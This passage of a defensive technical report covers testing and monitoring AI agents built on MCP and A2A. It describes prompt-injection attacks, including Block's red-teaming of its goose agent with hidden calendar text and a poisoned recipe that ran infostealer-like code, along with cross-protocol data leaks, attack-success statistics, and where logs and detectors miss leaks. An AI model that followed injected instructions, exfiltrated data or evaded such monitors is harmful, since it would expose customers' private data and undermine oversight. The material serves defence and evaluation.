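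Mahapatra's own study tests one way for data to cross from MCP to A2A, and an earlier experiment tests false approvals returned by an A2A agent. None of the descriptions mentions testing connections with ANP or the Agent Client Protocol, or the sequence AgentThread found, in which text from an MCP tool leads to an A2A agent gaining wider authority. A supplier could therefore report good results on separate MCP and A2A test suites without having tested the connection between the two protocols.

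Anas Mohiuddin Syed submitted a draft describing this gap to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, in June 2026. Syed calls an attacker's movement from one protocol to another "protocol pivoting" and warns that defences that treat each protocol separately do not address it. The draft is one person's proposal and has no official standing.

Established benchmarks need checking too. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, the older injection benchmark, before relying on it, and repaired faults in its standard scenarios. They also added three harmful goals: running an outsider's program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. They often got the agent to pursue these goals.

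### How to read the results

Some of the rules in the coverage table depend on ordinary code. For example, whether the customer database accepts an expired token should not vary between attempts. Running such a test 100 times under identical conditions tells the tester no more than running it once, as in the first misbinding experiment, where a fixed rule chose the provider. Testing under different conditions would be informative, such as with other servers, with other token types or under heavy load.

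A model's behaviour does vary, so the number of trials matters. Suppose the true violation rate is p and a team tests n independent scenarios. The probability of seeing no violation at all is

(1 − p)^n

The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence in a one-sided test, is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all ten scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is p = 1 − 0.05^0.1 = 0.26, so it could still fail about a quarter of the time.

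| Independent scenarios, all without a violation | Highest true rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 748 | 0.4% |

Shaikh and Montaruli measured the last rate in the most resistant model they tested. It would take about 750 clean scenarios to support a claim that another system does as well.

Running ten scenarios four times each does not give 40 independent samples, because a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. Statisticians estimate the effective number of samples as

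n_eff = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of scenarios, k is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario. If repeats are unrelated, ρ = 0 and the 40 trials are all independent. If repeats always agree, ρ = 1 and the 40 trials give only as much information as 10 independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to 40 / 2.5 = 16 independent trials, and a clean result would still be consistent with a rate of roughly 17%. Mahapatra avoids the problem by treating the scenario as the unit of analysis and reporting ten values for each model.

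Repeating each test helps find attacks that work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, a single run misses it 80% of the time, while four independent runs all miss it only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

The formulas also assume that the scenarios resemble what the system will face. Ten notes written by one tester may share a style that the model happens to resist, and no calculation corrects for that.

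#### Attackers who try again

CAISI measured how repeating attacks affected their success rate against an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt. When the team tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on each of the five tasks. The average success rate reached only 80%, which suggests that some tasks were much harder than others. NIST therefore recommends looking at each task separately. An average also gives equal weight to sending a harmless email to a stranger and emailing out a user's largest files, though the second does far more damage. The OWASP manual's metrics include pass@k, which here would mean the share of scenarios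 in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Attackers also change their methods, so a test that uses only published attacks may understate what a determined attacker can do. The strongest existing attack on that agent succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for the model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed these attacks on one random group of tasks and measured them on others, so the higher rate did not come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces that the team had not designed them for. The model is now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

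Public competitions apply more of this pressure than one company can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) describes a month-long challenge against agents running 22 models. Gray Swan (2025), which ran it with the UK institute that spring, counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, a rate of 3.4%. That rate includes every failed attempt by people who were still learning, so it does not estimate the chance that a skilled attacker eventually gets through.

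A later competition focused on instructions hidden in data. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, with at least one success against each. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. Testing a stronger model with attacks developed against a weak one may therefore make the stronger model look safer than it is.

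#### Tests that cannot tell systems apart

If every system passes a test, the test may have been too easy. One model in Mahapatra's study copied nothing under any of the three labels, so its results cannot show whether a label made a difference. A test can also be too hard to separate systems. In the hardest condition of the misbinding trials, three models chose the rival tool every time, so that condition could not show which of the three was weakest.

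Controls can also go untested. Mahapatra built the test software to block any unapproved call that would change data, but no model requested one, so the block was never triggered. The insurer can avoid this by confirming that the attack works with its filter switched off before testing the filter.

#### The cost to useful work

An assistant that refuses every request would pass every security test. AgentDojo therefore includes 97 ordinary tasks alongside its security cases, and Agent Security Bench, another benchmark in Huang's list, measures the balance between usefulness and security. The insurer should run normal address checks with each defence switched on and report the number of successes and false alarms.

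Some outcomes are neither a breach nor a finished task. Anbiaee and colleagues, for example, counted requests for clarification separately in their misbinding trials. Asking the user may be the safest response, but if an assistant asks at every step, employees will learn to approve without reading.

### Block's attack on its own agent

Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* is an unusually full public account of red-teaming an agent in daily use. Block, a payments company, developed goose, an open-source agent for coding and other tasks that connects to outside services through MCP. The Register had covered the exercise by January 2026 (Conffab, *Block red-teamed its own AI agent to run an infostealer*, 2026).

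The red team wanted to know how an outsider could use goose to compromise a Block employee. It searched the MCP extensions employees used for any that brought in outside text, and chose the one for Google Calendar because strangers could place invitations on an employee's calendar. The team used invisible characters to hide instructions in the invitations. The instructions were meant to make goose use its command-line tool to download and run a program that imitated data-stealing software.

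| Campaign | Route to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Hidden text in calendar invitations, about 50 a day | No success after about five days |
| Second | A "recipe", a reusable set of instructions for goose, presented at a fake training meeting | Several requests reached the team's server, but a typing error kept the program from running |
| Third | A recipe sent to goose's developers as part of a false bug report | An employee ran the recipe and the program started |

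The first campaign's failure is poor evidence that goose resisted the attack. Employees could choose among many models, and wording tuned to one might not work on another. The calendar extension was also updated during the campaign, after which it often fetched the wrong dates and never returned the hostile text. The team's trial runs had not triggered Google's daily limit on outside invitations, because invitations within a company are exempt.

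The successful attack instead relied on Goose adding a recipe's text to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a host gives a model, where it had more influence than text from a tool. The attack did not involve A2A, and it depended on persuading someone to run the recipe. The exercise therefore demonstrated a serious path into an employee's computer but did not measure how often tool-response injection works.

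Block's monitoring detected unusual behaviour soon after the third campaign began. The response team isolated the affected environment and worked with the red team to trace the sequence from the agent's prompt to the activity on the computer. Block does not report how long any of this took. Huang's guide suggests recording the time to detection and containment, and the number of hostile actions that went unnoticed, which would let a company compare exercises.

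Block responded by changing its calendar settings so that invitations from unknown senders appear only after the employee acknowledges them. Goose now removes the invisible characters from recipes and displays a recipe's instructions when someone loads it, and its developers have added a first version of injection detection. The security team also got better at connecting an agent's behaviour with events on the computer. Block does not report repeating the attack after these changes, so it is unclear whether they would stop a version with visible text and a more convincing story.

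## What runtime monitoring should record and stop

A red-team exercise ends after a few days or weeks, but the insurer's assistant reads new customer notes every day. Runtime monitoring covers this daily use. It records evidence of what the agent did, detects activity that breaks a rule or departs from a normal pattern, and alerts someone. It can also block an action before it happens.

Mistakes do more harm in some of these jobs than in others. A needless log entry uses a little storage, a needless alert takes up an analyst's time, and a needless block stops an employee's work. The insurer can detect a leak an hour later by searching its logs, but to block one it needs a control that checks every outgoing message before it is sent.

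### What a useful record holds

After an incident, an investigator has to work out who asked for what, which text the model had read and what data left the company. This requires recording eight items for each tool call or delegated task.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| User request | The employee's identity and original wording | Shows whether a later call belonged to the task |
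| Agent and provider identity | The login or key the host checked, and the configured connection | A displayed name proves nothing |
| Tool-description version | A hash of the description and input schema the model received | Reveals changes since the insurer approved the tool |
| Arguments | The exact inputs sent, after any filtering | Shows whose data the agent requested or released |
| Origin of the response | The server, the record and, if known, who wrote each field | Separates the insurer's text from a customer's |
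| Delegation | The rights granted, the recipient and the task | Shows whether rights grew along the way |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and the exact action they saw | Exposes false claims of approval |
| Outcome | The result, refusal or error | Separates an attempt from a completed action |

Some identifiers that MCP provides are poor substitutes for these items. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), hosts and servers should normally include their names and versions in messages. Nobody verifies these names, so they are useful for display and debugging but not for security decisions.

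MCP's request numbers are also unreliable for grouping log entries. A number must be unique only among requests still waiting for a reply, so the host can reuse it later. If a server needs an employee's confirmation before it finishes a call, the host repeats the call under a new number. Grouping by request number would then separate the confirmation from the original call. Grouping by connection doesn't work either, because a host may send unrelated requests over the same connection.

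### The identifier that links the records

Distributed tracing solves this problem by giving each task one identifier. The host creates it when the employee makes a request and attaches it to every tool call and message that follows. Each step also has its own identifier and records the identifier of the step that triggered it, so monitoring software can arrange all the steps, including those on different machines, into a single tree called a trace.

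MCP now reserves three field names for this information, which follow a W3C standard called Trace Context. Filling them in is optional. If hosts and servers do, one trace can follow a call from the host through the server to any system the server calls, according to MCP's release-candidate post. MCP's accepted proposal standardizes the names because development kits that used different ones would break the trace. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol would reserve the same names, so a trace could also include a code editor.

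MCP puts the trace identifier inside the message, whereas A2A's 2025 guidance for business users recommends sending it in the headers of each web request. The insurer's host therefore has to copy the identifier from one place to the other whenever a task crosses between the protocols. A gateway between the companies that forwards only selected headers has to include the trace headers.

Anyone who handles a message can change its shared identifier, so the identifier should never give access to anything. It shows that two events belong to the same task, but not that data from the first went into the second. The trace may also stop at the verification firm, whose agent A2A treats as opaque.

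The trace begins with the employee's request, so it won't include a customer's form submission from months earlier. To find out who wrote a hostile note, the investigator also needs the database's change history.

### Two normal logs and one leak

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to check the address of customer 4711. The joined trace contains five events.

| Time | Log | Event | How it looks alone |
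|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Host | The employee asks for an address check on customer 4711 | Routine request |
| 10:02:07 | MCP | The assistant reads record 4711, including a note the customer wrote | Permitted lookup |
| 10:02:11 | MCP | The assistant reads record 5820 | Permitted lookup |
| 10:02:16 | A2A | The assistant sends a task to the verification firm | Valid message to an approved partner |
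| 10:02:40 | A2A | The firm returns "match" | Completed task |

The employee is entitled to see both records, so the MCP log contains nothing unusual. The A2A log shows a successful task for a known partner. When the investigator joins the logs and opens the outgoing message, she finds the phone number and account number of customer 5820. The employee never asked about that customer, and the firm had no reason to receive the data.

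The trace shows that data leaked but not why. The customer's note may have led the model to look up the second record, or the model may have made a mistake without any attack. To find out which, the investigator would have to read the note and repeat the task in a test environment, several times if necessary.

Software can make the same comparison while the task is running. The host keeps the values it receives through MCP and searches for them in each A2A message before sending it. Mahapatra used this kind of exact matching to score the label experiment, with one log that covered both protocols in order.

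What a monitor searches for affects how many leaks it catches. Mahapatra also put a marker in each record to trace where text had come from. Claude Sonnet 5 usually copied customer values from the records labelled public, but the marker appeared in its messages at most once in 40 trials. A monitor that searched only for the marker would have missed nearly all of these leaks. Searching for the values, however, misses paraphrases and may flag common values, such as the name of a city.

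### What the specifications and conventions ask for

The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that hosts log tool use for audit, show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, and ask users to confirm sensitive operations. It leaves developers to decide which operations are sensitive. It does require servers to limit how often a caller can use their tools.

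The A2A guidance recommends that clients and servers both take part in tracing and keep detailed logs with task, session and other linking identifiers. It also recommends that servers publish metrics such as request and error rates. The guidance predates version 1.0, so the insurer should check the identifiers against the A2A version it runs and add A2A's context identifier.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for logs, measurements and traces. The April 2026 text of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires two fields for every model call, the operation type and the model's provider. Recording the model's input messages, standing instructions and tool definitions is opt-in. The project advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be very long.

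A default record would therefore omit the text an investigator most needs after an injection or a case of tool poisoning. To avoid storing the same long description thousands of times, the insurer can keep one copy of each version and put only its hash in the trace. It also has to check how much trace data its software keeps, because many tracing systems save only a sample. A sample is enough to find slow servers but could easily miss a single leak.

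The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway company TrueFoundry, reports that the AI and MCP conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36.0 or earlier not to switch versions by default. Two parts of the same assistant may therefore use different field names, and a detection rule written for one set of names could miss events that use the other.

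Zheng and colleagues used AgentThread to check the five protocols for complete audit records, and none passed. They classed MCP's failure as a gap in recommended practice because its specification recommended, but did not require, that hosts log security events. They classed A2A's failure as a missing safeguard because its specification did not require audit records. Tests on version 1.26.0 of the MCP kit and version 0.3.25 of the A2A kit confirmed both failures.

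The MCP tests used the November 2025 specification, before the trace fields were documented in July, but logging is still only a recommendation, so the main reason for MCP's failure remains. Even if both protocols required logs, neither set of records would cover the bridge between them, so the host has to record what it took from one protocol and sent through the other.

### Where the insurer can stop an action

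A gateway is a server that checks traffic between agents and tools. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* describes an A2A gateway that authenticates the caller, limits request rates and lets through only approved agent cards. The gateway can also compare parts of a request that should match. It should reject a request whose web address is for the billing department but whose access token is for customer support.

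MCP's July revision makes some of these checks easier. A server can mark certain tool inputs for the host to copy into web headers, where a gateway can read them without opening the message. The server must reject a request if the headers and message don't match. But the specification advises against copying personal data this way, because other systems on the route can read the headers. A gateway that limits lookups to one customer would therefore still have to open the message.

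Now that sessions have been removed, a gateway can't approve a session once and trust everything after it. Kale argues that it has to inspect every call. Kale also reports that the US National Security Agency warned in its May 2026 guidance that organisations were adopting MCP faster than its security model was maturing.

Some tool calls never reach a gateway, because a local MCP server exchanges text with the host on the same computer and a web page's tools run inside the browser. The host has to log and check those calls itself. For network traffic, the insurer can set the customer database to accept connections only from the gateway and set its firewall to block all outgoing connections from the host except those to the gateway.

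If agents use ANP's end-to-end encryption, a gateway cannot inspect their messages, but the insurer's host can still inspect a message before encrypting it or a reply after decrypting it. The insurer's host cannot see messages between the verification firm's agent and a subcontractor, so the firm has to monitor those.

#### Changed tool descriptions

The host can raise an alert when a tool's hash no longer matches the approved version. For the customer database, it should also withhold the changed tool from the model until someone reviews it.

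Some differences are harmless. An MCP server may show different tools to callers with different permissions, so a claims handler and a manager may correctly receive different lists. The host should compare each tool with the approved version of that tool instead of hashing the whole list. This also prevents false alarms when a server changes the order of its tools, which servers are advised not to do.

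#### Approval before consequential actions

An approval requirement stops an action until a person has decided on it. To unblock an action, Mahapatra's test software accepted approval only from its own records, never from the model or a remote agent.

That block covered only calls that would change data, so it would not have stopped the leak of customer 5820's details. The insurer needs a second rule for data leaving the company. It should also tie each approval to the exact recipient and content, so that changing either one requires a new approval.

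The insurer can let routine checks through without approval when the message contains only the name and address of the customer in the request, so that employees don't get used to approving without reading. When a message contains anything else, the host would show the employee the extra data and its destination and ask for approval. If employees approve nearly all of these prompts within a second or two, the insurer should assume they aren't reading them and rely on another control.

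#### Limits on destinations

A list of permitted destinations can stop the assistant from sending data to an unknown server. It should cover web addresses that the host loads when it displays an answer, since EchoLeak used that route. But in the example the data went to an approved partner, so the insurer also needs a rule about which data may go to each destination.

### Rules that follow the data

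The host can enforce such a rule by labelling each value with its source when it arrives and keeping that label as the value moves through the task. A phone number from record 5820 would keep its label even after the model copied it into a message. This is difficult in an ordinary agent, because the model's output does not show which words came from which source.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids the problem by separating the planning of a task from the reading of untrusted text. Applied to the address check, it would work as follows:

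1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the list of tools, but no customer records. It writes a short program that fetches record 4711, extracts the address and sends it to the verification firm.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. If the address is buried in free text, a second model extracts it. This model reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools.
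4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may receive it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the insurer's policies. It stops a forbidden call or asks the employee.

A hostile note in record 4711 could not add a lookup of record 5820, because the planning model never reads the note and the second model has no tools. The note could still lead the second model to extract the wrong address. The policies would limit where that address could be sent but would not correct it.

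Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The loss of 7 percentage points is modest for a defence that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. The guarantee covers only the rules the interpreter enforces, so a careless policy would still allow a leak. The planning model also reads tool descriptions, so the insurer still needs separate protection against tool poisoning.

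CaMeL suits the address check because the steps are known in advance. It works less well when an employee asks the assistant to read a letter and do whatever it requires, because the plan then depends on untrusted text. CaMeL's labels also exist only inside its interpreter. If the insurer wanted the verification firm to respect them, the two companies would have to agree on a format and on what each label permits.

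To use CaMeL, developers would have to rebuild the host around its interpreter. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) criticises CaMeL for this and for its extra delay and cost. The paper promotes an alternative, but its criticism is fair for companies that use a finished product and cannot change its internal design.

### What A2AS proposes and what it has measured

A2AS is a framework with five controls for protecting agents at runtime. Despite its name, it is separate from the A2A protocol. Its authors, who include staff from Amazon, Google, Meta and JPMorganChase, published version 1.0 on 29 September 2025.

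| Control | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour certificates | List the tools, files and actions an agent may use | Code that blocks everything else |
| Authenticated prompts | Attach a hash to each input | Code that rejects altered text |
| Security boundaries | Put tags around text from users and tools | The model treating tagged text with caution |
| In-context defences | Tell the model to distrust outside instructions | The model following that advice |
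| Codified policies | Put the company's rules into the context | The model applying the rules correctly |

Neelou and colleagues claim that the in-context defences significantly reduce successful attacks, but they report no experiments or figures. Their three use cases, including an assistant that reads a hostile invoice, describe how the controls should work. They list benchmarks for the context protections as future research.

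In the closest measurement, by Maloyan and Namiot, a written warning to the model reduced successful cross-server attacks by less than a quarter. They did not test A2AS, and its combination of tags, warnings and policies might do better. But the three controls at the bottom of the table, like that warning, work only if the model follows them. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret the rules differently and small models may not follow them reliably.

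The A2AS paper compares its framework to HTTPS, the encrypted protocol for web traffic. The comparison fits only part of the framework. A hash can show that nobody altered a customer's note after the host received it, but a hostile note would also have a valid hash.

Behaviour certificates are more promising because code outside the model enforces them. An assistant whose certificate allowed only reading could not change a record, whatever instructions a note contained. But the insurer's assistant legitimately reads customer records and sends messages to the verification firm. A certificate that permitted both would also have permitted the leak of customer 5820's details, unless it limited what data the messages could contain.

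### False alarms and missed leaks

Real leaks are likely to be rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If π is the share of tasks that contain a leak, s the share of leaks the detector catches and f the share of harmless tasks it flags, the proportion of alerts that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 10 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly tasks leak data. A detector that catches 90% of leaks and flags 1% of harmless tasks would produce 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so only one alert in twelve would be real. If the insurer cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05% without missing more leaks, there would be about 5 false alerts, and nearly two-thirds of all alerts would be real.

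Combining conditions can reduce false alarms. Looking up a second customer is often legitimate, and so is sending a message to the verification firm. An alert that fires only when an outgoing message contains data from a customer outside the request would ignore most ordinary work. This condition is specific enough that the insurer could also use it to block the message. Vaguer signs, such as an unusual number of lookups, could just alert an analyst.

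A supplier's detection rate is hard to use without the false-alarm rate and a description of the attacks. Block's monitoring detected its red team's third campaign against an agent in daily use, which is encouraging, but one campaign is too few to establish a detection rate. Neither Mahapatra's study nor AgentThread tested how often a monitor would detect a leak.

The insurer can measure its own detection rate by running its red-team scenarios with monitoring switched on. It should count a leak as caught only if an analyst received the alert, and record separately whether the alert came before the data left. As with a clean red-team result, a perfect score on a few scenarios would not rule out missed attacks.

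### Logs that hold secrets

A record detailed enough to explain a leak contains much of the private data that leaked. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to include personal information. An attacker who could not get into the customer database might find its contents in the monitoring system, which more employees may be able to access.

Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) prohibits servers from including credentials, personal data or internal details that could help an attacker in the log messages they send to a host. MCP is phasing out this logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records. The prohibition applies only to those messages, not to a separate audit log kept by the insurer. Without customer numbers, an audit log could not show that the assistant had read the wrong record.

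The insurer can put identifiers, times and hashes in the main trace and keep the full messages in a separate encrypted store. Only investigators would have access to that store, and the insurer would delete its contents after a fixed period. Neither place should contain access tokens. Phone numbers and customer numbers need a hash made with a secret key, because otherwise someone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

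Trace fields can also carry data out of the company. MCP reserves three of them, and one, baggage, holds extra information that software passes along with the request. If a developer put a customer's name there to make searching easier, the host might send it to the verification firm along with the trace identifier. The host should remove everything from this field that the firm does not need.

Hostile text that the host has logged can still manipulate an agent that reads the log. A2AS describes a use case in which an agent monitoring a company's systems reads an injected instruction in a log file and passes it to other agents that can make changes. If the insurer uses an AI agent to review its alerts, that agent will read the same customer notes as the assistant. It should therefore have no tools for changing systems or sending data outside the company, and a person should decide how to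 act on its findings.
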